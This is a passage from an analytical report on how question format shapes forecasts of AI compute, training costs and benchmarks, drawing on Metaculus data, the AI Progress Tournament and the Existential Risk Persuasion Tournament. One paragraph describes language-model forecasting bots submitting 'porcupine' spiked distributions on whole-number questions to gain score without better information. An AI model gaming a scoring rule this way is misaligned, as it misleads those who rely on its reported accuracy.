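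Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys*, tested more formats and got a less favourable result for the balls. They showed about 3,600 people 100 invented election results in quick succession and randomly gave each person one of five formats. Two were interval questions, which asked for the most likely vote share and then for the chances of a result below 40% and above 60% in the wide version, or below 45% and above 55% in the narrow one. The quantile question asked for the 25%, 50% and 75% points. A fourth question, proposed by the economist Charles Manski, asked people for their own most likely, lowest and highest values, then for the chances of a result beyond those two extremes. The fifth format was the balls.

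They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure how far the average stated belief was from the true distribution. The table adds up their figures for two symmetric distributions and for two lopsided ones. Its last column comes from a separate survey of 500 people, who used the same formats to forecast Donald Trump's share of the popular vote in November 2020.

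| Format | Distance, symmetric | Distance, lopsided | Standard deviation of Trump forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski question | 0.17 | 0.10 | 5.4 points |
| Quantiles | 0.05 | 0.60 | 7.5 points |
| Balls in bins | 0.19 | 0.73 | 13.1 points |
| Wide intervals | 0.74 | 0.57 | 17.9 points |
| Narrow intervals | 0.55 | 0.93 | 16.3 points |

Quantiles were the best format for symmetric distributions but much weaker for lopsided ones. They may therefore work poorly for forecasts of compute and cost, which are usually lopsided when people think in dollars or operations. Quantiles were also the only format that produced overprecision, meaning distributions that were too narrow. For one distribution with a true standard deviation of 6.4 points, the average quantile answers implied 5.1, while the other formats generally gave distributions that were too wide.

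Asking people to check their quantiles helped. After they gave their three quantiles, the survey showed them the four ranges these created, asked whether a result was equally likely to land in each, and let them correct their answers. For the widest lopsided distribution, the distance for the quantile question was 0.47 with this check and 0.98 without it.

The ranking of the formats depends partly on how the analysts processed the answers. Leemann and colleagues fitted a beta curve to the answers in every format, and the true distributions were also beta curves. This favours formats that ask for only a few numbers, because the fitted curve fills in the rest correctly, but an analyst forecasting AI costs does not know which family of curves is right.

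The Trump survey had no true distribution to compare the forecasts with, but it shows how much the format can change a real forecast. Leemann and colleagues judged the three widest results implausible based on past elections. If the forecasts were bell curves centred on 48%, the standard deviation from the Manski question would imply about a 1% chance that Trump would win more than 60% of the vote, and the standard deviation from the wide intervals would imply about 25%.

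## Yes-or-no and continuous questions about AI on Metaculus

More than 2,000 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus have forecast computing power, benchmark scores and other AI quantities and events, in both yes-or-no and continuous questions, and many of those questions now have answers. The experiments on quantiles and bins randomised the format but did not cover AI. On Metaculus, nobody assigned questions or people to formats at random, so a gap in accuracy between the formats may come from the questions themselves.

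### Entering a curve

Metaculus introduced continuous questions on December 31, 2016, in the post *Me-calculus*. The question writer chooses a range of values and a linear or logarithmic scale, and the forecaster uses sliders to shape a curve over that range. The page shows the curve as a density or cumulative distribution, and lists the forecaster's 25% point, median and 75% point next to the community's.

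The scale affects the forecast even when the forecaster leaves the curve flat. On a range from $1 billion to $100 billion, a flat curve gives a 9% chance of a cost below $10 billion on a linear scale and a 50% chance on a logarithmic scale.

Each end of the range is either closed or open. A closed end suits a quantity that cannot go further, such as a benchmark score of 100%. An open end lets forecasters put some probability beyond the range, which a question about training costs would need at the top. According to Metaculus, all of its older questions had closed ends. When an outcome lands outside an open range, Metaculus scores the forecast as if it had answered a yes-or-no question about passing the limit. For example, if the range ends at $20 billion and the cost turns out to be $50 billion, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster gave to a cost above $20 billion.

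Metaculus also changed the shape of the curve, replacing the original normal (Gaussian) curve with a logistic one because, as *Numerical question updates* explains, its tails are slightly less punishing. Suppose a forecaster's median is $10 billion on a linear scale, with quartiles at $8 billion and $12 billion. The normal curve gives a 0.04% chance of a cost above $20 billion, and the logistic curve gives 0.4%. Many forecasters who set those sliders would not have known which of these probabilities they were submitting. Even the logistic curve was too restrictive for some forecasts, so Metaculus later let people combine up to five curves with different weights. A forecaster can now add a wide curve with a 10% weight to represent the chance of something unexpected.

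Unlike a single curve, a set of separate questions about the same quantity can produce incoherent forecasts. Metaculus lets writers put related yes-or-no questions on one page, and it takes the community's median for each question separately. Suppose three people divide their probability among three bins as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the median for every bin is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%.

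Metaculus hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens so that the earliest answers don't anchor later ones. Forecasters on continuous questions must still see the range, and its ends may influence them in the same way as the edges of bins, but the published analyses of AI questions did not vary the range.

### Comparing the two formats

In 2023 Metaculus published its record on AI in response to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were "near chance". The analysis covered every resolved yes-or-no and continuous question about AI, and averaged each forecast's score over the time the question was open. It scored both the community prediction, which was a median weighted towards recent forecasts, and the "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards the extremes. Lower scores are better.

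| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 64 | 88 |
| Number of forecasts | 10,497 | 13,683 |
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

A forecaster who knows nothing would give 50% on a yes-or-no question and a flat curve on a continuous one. Metaculus rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS an average of Brier scores over all the thresholds in the range. It therefore treated the two columns as roughly comparable and concluded that the community had done considerably better on continuous questions.

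The raw scores can't support this conclusion because they aren't comparable across the two formats. In the bottom row, a flat curve, which reflects no knowledge of the answer, scored 0.172 on the continuous questions, better than the community's 0.207 on the yes-or-no ones.

The flat curve does well because many of the thresholds inside a range are easy. If the outcome is in the middle of the range, a threshold a tenth of the way up costs the flat curve only 0.01, because it gives that threshold a 10% chance of being too high. Only thresholds near the outcome cost as much as 0.25. Averaging over all of them gives a simple formula:

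CRPS of a flat curve = 1/12 + d²

Here d is the distance from the outcome to the middle of the range, as a fraction of the range. The score is 1/12 (0.083) for an outcome in the middle and 1/3 for one at either edge. The reported score of 0.172 implies that d was typically about 0.3. Outcomes scattered evenly over the ranges would have produced almost the same score, 0.167.

A fairer comparison is how much the community improved on the know-nothing forecast. The community's score was 17% lower than that forecast's on yes-or-no questions and 44% lower on continuous ones. This still favours continuous questions, but the size of their improvement depends on the range the question writer chose. For the same outcome, the invented forecast of training costs scored 0.073 on a range up to $20 billion, which is 58% lower than a flat curve's score, and 0.013 on a range up to $110 billion, which is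 96% lower.

The questions also differed in substance. Some yes-or-no questions asked whether a company would do something or a law would pass, which is a different task from extrapolating a trend. Separating the effect of the format from the effect of the questions would require a randomised comparison on the same quantity, which Metaculus's data can't provide.

The Brier score of 0.207 is not as bad as it looks, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes for its 64 questions, assuming the community was calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But the community did better on other topics. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives the community's Brier score on all questions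 as 0.126, also averaged over the time they were open, so the AI questions were either harder or less well forecast.

### Ranges that missed 14 times out of 16

The community's curves could beat a flat curve and still be too narrow. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, checked their width in 2021 on 16 resolved numeric questions with a clear bearing on the speed of AI progress. He used the community's forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime. Two of the outcomes fell between the community's 25% and 75% points, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight.

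If the forecasts had been calibrated and the questions independent, the probability of two hits or fewer would have been about 0.2%. The questions were not fully independent, because a single shock can affect several at once. For example, bitcoin mining caused a surge in the price of graphics chips that upset the forecast for at least one question. But even if the 16 questions were equivalent to only eight independent ones, with one hit, the probability of one hit or fewer would be 3.5%.

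Progress was faster than the community expected on eight of the questions and slower on the other eight. Misses in both directions are a sign of overprecision. Both hits were on questions about the number of papers that would appear on a topic, which is easier to extrapolate than most quantities.

Dillon's yes-or-no questions had the opposite problem. Their Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what a calibrated community would have expected, so there was no sign of overconfidence. But the typical forecaster expected about 17 of the 41 developments to happen, and 11 did. Dillon calculated a probability of about 2.5% for 11 or fewer, again assuming independence. He read this as weak evidence that the community expected AI to move too fast. Another explanation is that people lean towards "yes" on any topic. About 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "no", close to the 73% for these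 AI questions.

Question type therefore affected which mistakes an evaluator could find. Yes-or-no questions about new developments can show that people tend to expect too much, but a small set of them gives little evidence about whether people's ranges are too narrow.

Six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than forecast. This sample favours early events, because a date question can resolve only once the event happens, and the questions about slower events were still open.

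### Why the CRPS hides overprecision

A community whose ranges miss 14 times out of 16 can still get a good CRPS. A forecaster who puts all the probability on one value gets a CRPS equal to the size of the miss. Someone who did this on every question and missed by just under a tenth of the question's range on average would match the community's 0.096. The log score would penalize that forecaster far more severely.

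In a milder case, outcomes might follow a logistic distribution around the forecasters' medians, while every forecaster draws a logistic curve a quarter as wide as it should be. The middle 50% of each curve would then contain about 14% of outcomes, or roughly two in 16, as in Dillon's data.

| Curve | Increase in average CRPS | Increase in average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 19% | 2.4 |
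| Normal (outcomes also normal) | 21% | 6.1 |

Lower is better for both scores. A log score that is 2.4 higher means that the curves typically gave the actual outcome less than a tenth of the density that properly wide curves would have given it. An evaluator who saw only the 19% increase in CRPS would probably attribute it to a hard set of questions.

In the 2023 analysis, the community prediction and the Metaculus prediction had close CRPS values on continuous AI questions, at 0.096 and 0.103. The community was more clearly ahead on the log score as Metaculus then reported it, where higher is better, by 0.97 to 0.84. In a reply to a reader, one of the analysts said that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions, and that pushing its forecasts towards the extremes made this worse. The CRPS can't rise above 1 however confident the mistake, so the added overconfidence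 barely affected it.

Metaculus now uses the log score for all question types, after considering scores that use the whole distribution, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). One analyst described the log score as more appealing in theory but probably noisier in practice.

The current scores can't show which format people forecast better, because Metaculus scales them so that the averages roughly match. In November 2023, the average "baseline score" (improvement over a know-nothing forecast) was +13 for both types of question. But the worst possible score is −897 on a yes-or-no question, which a user gets by giving an event the minimum probability of 0.1% and then seeing it happen. The worst score on a continuous question is −230, partly because Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve. A forecaster who is sure that a cost will stay below $10 billion can therefore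 lose almost four times as many points by answering a threshold question as by drawing a curve.

### The AI Progress Tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a set of AI questions on Metaculus with prize money, which gave the site a better chance of getting careful forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. He checked where each outcome fell in the Metaculus prediction's probability distribution when the question closed to new forecasts.

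The forecasts had no overall bias because errors in different directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain this.

Prieto's compute examples are the performance per dollar of the best graphics chip and the total power of the world's 500 fastest public supercomputers, so the compute result does not mean that forecasters expected training runs to be larger than they were. Prieto notes that scientists mostly use those supercomputers for numerical simulations, and that some of the fastest contained no graphics chips.

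The tournament forecasts had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus (higher is better, and a flat curve scores zero). If these are natural logarithms, as in Metaculus's current rules, forecasts typically gave the outcome about twice the density of a flat curve in the tournament and about nine times across the site. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the flat curve. Scores were not worse on questions that closed longer before their answers were known, or better on questions with more forecasters.

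Peter Muehlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, objected to both of these measures. Even a perfect forecaster doesn't always beat a flat curve. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats a forecast of equal chances for all 11 totals only two times in three, because an unlikely total comes up the other third of the time. So 70% is not obviously a poor result. Muehlbacher also noted that many AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual for Metaculus, so forecasts on a typical question could draw on later information.

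The size of the misses is harder to excuse. When a forecast was too bullish (the outcome was below the median), the outcome was below the 10% point more than half the time. With calibrated forecasts, that would happen one time in five. Prieto checked whether any of the biggest surprises were near misses, such as a paper published a day too late to count, and found none.

This seems to conflict with a statistical test in the same analysis, which found no sign that the 69 outcomes were unevenly distributed over the curves. But the test is weak with so few questions. By a standard approximation, 17 outcomes could have fallen below the 10% point, where seven would be expected, without a statistically significant result.

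An earlier Metaculus series on AI, which ran in late 2019 and early 2020, used both formats and drew top forecasters and AI safety experts. Its 11 resolved continuous questions had an average log score of 1.77, far better than the tournament's. On its 23 yes-or-no questions, Prieto found very weak evidence of underconfidence. His estimate implies that forecasts of 70% should have been about 85%, but the data are also consistent with perfect calibration. Dillon also used questions from this part of the site, so the two samples probably overlap. Forecasters could have scored well when questions closed even if their ranges were too narrow a quarter of the way through, because they had learned more by the end.

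All of these results describe past forecasts. Most of the tournament questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon afterwards, and forecasters who underestimated benchmarks in 2021 have since had several years to adjust.

### Professionals against bots, by question type

Metaculus has more recent results by question type from its contests between professional forecasters and bots built on language models. In each contest, ten professionals and the ten best bots answer the same questions, usually around 100. The effect of format on either group cannot be isolated from these results, because the questions again differ between formats. The questions cover AI, politics, health, the economy and other topics, and Metaculus does not report the AI results separately.

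Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table's early 2025 results come from Wilson and Bash, its spring 2026 results from Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and its results for the following season from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

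| Contest | Yes-or-no | Numeric | Multiple choice | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | – | – | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | – | – | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −9.8 | −8.7 | −37.5 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −14.8 | −23.2 | −32.9 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 | +3.5 | −5.0 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | – | – | – | −0.3 |

The 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions, and the summer 2026 figure covers all question types together. By then the bot and professional teams were practically level, and the gap between them was far from statistically significant (p = 0.94), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

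Metaculus has suggested that the professionals' lead over the bots tends to be larger on questions that are not yes-or-no. This held for multiple-choice questions in all three contests that have a breakdown by question type. Some of those questions are binned in the sense used here, such as one that divided the global temperature ranking for March 2026 into warmest on record, second or third, fourth to tenth, and lower. Others have options with no natural order. The bots did worse on numeric questions than on yes-or-no ones in only one of the three contests, and in spring 2026 they beat the professionals on numeric questions.

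That numeric lead may be luck. It totals 73 points over 21 continuous questions, so a single question on which the bots gave the outcome two to four times as much density as the professionals did would account for all of it. Metaculus's published limits imply that it halves the log difference on continuous questions. If the head-to-head scores follow the same rule, as they probably do, the factor is about four; otherwise it is about two. The multiple-choice score for spring 2026 rests on only nine questions.

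Metaculus also combines a team's forecasts differently in the two formats, taking the median of the ten probabilities for a yes-or-no question and averaging the ten curves for a numeric one. An average of curves centred on different values is wider than a typical curve, so if each member's curve is too narrow, averaging corrects part of the error. The median of ten overconfident probabilities, however, is usually overconfident too.

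Some features of the numeric format favour bots in particular. For example, Metaculus rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range, so bots avoid the low scores their worst numeric answers would get. Humans can't submit such forecasts either, but they are presumably less likely to try.

Bots can also exploit questions whose answers must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. A bot can submit a curve with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between, which a person would have to build by hand. If the spikes cover a quarter of the scale, the density at the outcome is four times as high, and the bot gains at least 69 points without any better information about deliveries. Metaculus calls these "porcupine" distributions. When it finds them, it converts the question to a discrete format that scores the probability of each whole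 number.

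## Compute, cost and benchmark forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked selected forecasters directly about the cost of AI training and the price of compute. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and recruited 169 people: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The tournament did not randomise the format of its AI questions, so it can't show how a different format would have changed the answers. It is useful because some of the outcomes are now known and the participants wrote down their reasons. A separate survey of the public did vary the wording, but its questions were about extinction, not compute.

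Participants first forecast alone. They then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later each superforecaster group merged with an expert group to debate and forecast again, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task. The tournament had 59 questions, and the institute's count of 172 presumably treats each date as a separate question.

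### Five values for each date

On numerical questions, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile forecasts. Zhu and colleagues later found that forecasters' rankings are more consistent with this format than when forecasters assign probabilities to bins.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gives the wording of the two questions about money. One asked for the amount "spent on compute in the largest AI experiment", and the other for "the lowest price, in 2021 US dollars, of 1 GFLOPS" (a billion calculations per second) on a widely used processor. Both asked for separate forecasts for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar converted the prices into calculations per dollar. The table shows the superforecasters' answers for the end of 2024.

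| Quantity | Low end of 90% range | Median | High end of 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest AI experiment | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million |
| Calculations per dollar | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each of these questions, and just five or six of the experts specialised in AI.

Each end of a range is the median of the group's answers for that percentile. The range shows how uncertain a typical forecaster was about the outcome, so Hadshar's description of it as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate is misleading. The range also leaves out disagreement between forecasters. If three people give ranges of $10–30 million, $20–70 million and $60–200 million, the medians of the ends are $20 million and $70 million, which is the second person's range. Averaging the three probability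 distributions, as Metaculus does for numeric questions, would give a much wider range.

### Spending on the largest training run

For the largest amount ever spent on a training run by the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the superforecasters' median with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which put the largest training run of 2023 at $60 million. Since the largest amount ever spent cannot fall, the superforecasters' median was already too low within a year.

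Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training large models grows by a factor of 2.4 each year and that the most advanced ones now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At that rate, a cost of $60 million would rise to $144 million in one year, about twice the top of the superforecasters' range. The $144 million figure is an extrapolation for 2024, not an official resolution of the question, and cost estimates depend on how the analyst accounts for the hardware.

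The teams' written arguments suggest that the centre and width of the forecasts were wrong for the same reason. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. The superforecasters' 5% point was also $10 million, which meant no growth. Their 95% point was seven times as high, which implies growth of about 2.5 times a year from November 2022 to the end of 2024. A typical superforecaster who started from $10 million therefore gave only about a 5% chance to growth at the rate Epoch AI has since reported.

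Forecasters had reason to distrust trends. A 2018 OpenAI analysis found that the compute used for the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months. One team calculated that, on that trend, the largest run of 2021 should have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Other teams mentioned cost-cutting at large technology companies and a shortage of training data. Many forecasters therefore multiplied the current cost by a modest factor, so an error in their figure for the current cost affected all five of their values.

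The figure for the current cost may well have been wrong. Hadshar points out that the question covered unreleased models, so a secret run that cost more than any published one would have counted. Some forecasters mentioned that the most expensive experiments might not be public, but they took this as a reason for a lower forecast. The debates didn't help. On the spending question, the experts started far above the superforecasters and came down, while the superforecasters moved up only a little.

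The forecasts for 2050 look even worse. Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling of spending every 8.4 years from 2024. At that rate, spending would rise from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050, which is within the range Epoch AI gives for leading models today. The typical 95th-percentile forecast for 2050 is about $1 billion.

Hadshar's other post also derives a range for annual growth in spending, from 6.4% to 11%, by joining the low ends for 2024 and 2050 and then the high ends. This assumes that a low outcome in 2024 would be followed by a low one in 2050. Someone who thought the two were unrelated could give the same quantiles while thinking that growth of nearly 20% a year (from $10 million to $1 billion) or no growth was possible. Separate quantiles for each date don't show how a forecaster thinks the two outcomes are related, so an analyst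 who wants a growth rate would do better to ask for it directly.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, did better working partly from company budgets. In 2020 she forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, partly because companies such as Google could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of her model, judges her forecasts of spending and of calculations per dollar to have been pretty close. Cotra also made more optimistic assumptions about growth, so the comparison reflects differences in reasoning more than in question format.

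### An outdated article in the question

The superforecasters were more clearly wrong about the price of compute. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate was already below their 90% range for the end of 2024. Because the record low price can only fall, the 2024 price would also be below that range.

The question seems to have caused much of the error, because its description linked to a Wikipedia article with old prices. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many forecasters predicted that compute in 2024 would cost more than it already did in 2022. This resembles anchoring, but no control group saw the question without the link, and the forecasters may simply have trusted the organisers. Either way, their ranges were too narrow for people who had not checked the prices they started from.

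Part of the gap may come from different definitions of price. The question used a chip's retail price at release, and Cotra estimates that large companies pay two to three times less.

A threshold question can give forecasters a starting point. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ calculations before June 2027. The background text says that Grok 4, the largest model when the question opened, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, so readers know that the threshold is twice the record. But the threshold could also anchor their forecasts, and people who would have expected 10²⁸ might not say so because nobody asks them.

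The tournament's median forecasts for spending and price together imply that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, though combining two medians gives only a rough figure. Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 20 times as much.

### Turning quantiles into a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, gives the probability that each group assigned to the outcome. Three of the outcomes were top scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

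| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute's post doesn't explain how it calculated these figures. The probability of any exact score is close to zero, so they are presumably the chances of an outcome at least as high as the actual one, or at least as early in the case of the Olympiad. To get such a chance from five quantiles, an analyst finds the two quantiles on either side of the outcome and interpolates between them. For example, if a forecaster's 75% point is a score of 72 and the 95% point is 85, the chance of reaching 80 is between 5% and 25%, and a straight line between the points gives 12.7%.

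This works for outcomes between the 5% and 95% points. Beyond them, the analyst has to assume a shape for the tail. Suppose the same forecaster has a median of 65 and the outcome is 90. Spreading the last 5% of probability evenly between the 95% point of 85 and the maximum score of 100 gives a 3.3% chance of reaching 90, while a bell curve through the median and the 95% point gives 2.0%. These estimates are close because scores can't exceed 100.

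Spending has no maximum, so the assumed shape of the distribution's tail matters far more. The table shows the chance of a training run costing at least $144 million, based on the superforecasters' median of $35 million and 95th percentile of $70 million.

| Assumed tail | Chance of $144 million or more |
|---|---|
| Last 5% spread evenly on a log scale from $70 million to $1 billion | 3.6% |
| Bell curve on a log scale | 1 in 2,500 |
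| Bell curve in dollars | 1 in 6.6 million |

All three agree with the forecasters' median and 95% point. If a review reported any of them as the probability forecasters "assigned", the figure would mostly reflect the reviewer's own assumption. If the superforecasters gave years at the same five probabilities, their 2.3% for the Olympiad has the same problem, because it is below the lowest of the five.

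### Errors of the centre

The benchmark results are safer to interpret because none of the six figures is below 5%. If the figures mean what they appear to mean, the MATH score was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 79th percentile of the experts'. All three benchmark scores were above both groups' medians but within their 90% ranges.

This pattern suggests that the superforecasters' medians were too low. Wider ranges would have helped up to a point. If their distributions were bell curves, doubling their width around the same medians would have raised the probabilities for the three benchmark outcomes to about 25%, 23% and 34%, close to the experts' figures. But all three outcomes would still have been above the medians, however wide the ranges.

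If the four outcomes were independent and the superforecasters' forecasts were calibrated, a combined result at least this surprising would occur about 0.8% of the time (by Fisher's method for combining probabilities), so chance is an unlikely explanation for their errors. For the experts the figure is 13%, which is no real evidence of miscalibration. The outcomes were not independent, since the same progress in language models drove all four, so even the superforecasters' figure overstates the evidence of miscalibration.

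If threshold questions had been set exactly at the four outcomes, the table's probabilities would give an average Brier score of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, but that comparison is unfair because only an organiser who already knew the results could set such thresholds, and every question would resolve "yes". A perfectly calibrated forecaster's probability of reaching the realised value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, which gives an average Brier score of one third. Compared with one third, the superforecasters still did badly, and the experts were moderately worse than expected.

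Real forecasters might also have answered such a question differently. In the weighted-average model of partition dependence, a threshold question has two bins, so a person who gives 25% weight to an equal split between them and believes the chance is 9.3% would report 19.5%. That is close to the experts' figure for MATH, even though the person would know nothing more about AI. Nobody has run this comparison on a benchmark.

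Forecasters also underestimated MATH scores outside the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, in which the MATH result fell far into the right tail of the forecasters' distributions. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and the Metaculus community's were the best calibrated.

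The quantile format doesn't push all forecasts in the same direction. In the same tournament, forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. If the format had made people too cautious about growth, it should have done so here too.

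### Simple rules and the median forecaster

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

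Individual participants nonetheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which such rules predict well. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of AI benchmarks, where assuming no change would have missed the surge in scores.

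What a trend rule would have predicted for training costs also depends on which systems are used to estimate the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that costs grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year up to July 2022 across all the systems it studied, but only 1.6 a year in a group of six large-scale ones. A cost of $10 million in late 2022 would grow to about $115 million by the end of 2024 at the first rate and $27 million at the second. The superforecasters' median of $35 million was higher than the forecast from the large-scale trend, which might have seemed more relevant.

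Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, several times the largest gap between groups. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Combining several people's answers therefore seems more useful to an organiser with a limited budget than finding the right kind of people. A median reduces the effect of wild individual answers, which are common with quantile questions, but it can't correct an error that most of the group shares, such as an outdated price for compute.

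### Percentages and odds

Forecasters need to give very small probabilities when a threshold is far above the outcome they expect, and the institute found that people's small probabilities depend greatly on a question's wording. Its 2023 report on the tournament included a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction by 2100 and 2% to extinction caused by AI.

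In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their forecasts as a "1-in-X" chance. The median was 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower, respectively, than the medians when people answered in percentages.

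The follow-up changed both the unit and the examples. Both medians were close to the newborn-president example, so the examples may have acted as anchors. People who answer in percentages may also treat 1% as the smallest normal answer. A reader online proposed separating the two explanations by showing one group the rare examples as percentages and having another group answer in odds after seeing only everyday examples.

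An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, argued that the wording probably affected tournament participants less, because most experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The employee added that the size of the effect had surprised the team. Another commenter agreed that the effect would be smaller but noted that it could still be large. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

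Wording did affect some of the experts' other answers. In a survey at the end of the tournament, Hadshar reports, their median probability that world economic output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year was 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100. The first question called this event "transformative AI" and the second asked about growth, but the event was the same, so it can't be less likely by the later date. The superforecasters made the same mistake with a smaller gap, giving 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. About 36% of experts gave artificial general intelligence at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 61% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The two extra years are unlikely to explain that difference.

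The tournament's materials may have influenced the experts too. The background text on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and the experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%. These figures might be close by coincidence, or because many of the experts already agreed with the people whose estimates were listed.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five research topics. The institute's post on the 2025 review still included such methods among its upcoming projects, along with a panel of experts on AI progress.

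For questions about compute and cost, the choice of unit matters most when the forecaster turns out to be wrong. Suppose a question had asked in 2022 whether any training run would cost at least $144 million by the end of 2024. A sceptical forecaster might have answered 3.6% in a percentage format or "1 in 2,500" in an odds format, and meant much the same thing by both. If the event happened, the two answers would get similar Brier scores, 0.93 and 1.00, but log scores of 3.3 and 7.8.

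## Public surveys of AI progress: best guesses and 90% intervals

Unlike tournaments, which select their forecasters, public surveys are open to anyone. Two surveys from November 2024 asked the public for numerical forecasts about AI in different formats. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, asked for 90% ranges. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked for one best guess per quantity and an optional 80% range. Neither survey randomised the format, but both are useful for other reasons. Carlini's ranges can be checked for overprecision without knowing the outcomes, and AI Digest showed respondents current values that may have acted as anchors.

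### Finding overprecision before the outcomes

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that people hold confident opinions about AI but state them too vaguely for anyone to refute. The article includes a quiz of about 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half are yes-or-no questions, which readers answer with a probability. For the other half, readers give a range that they are 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 with updates on how their forecasts were doing.

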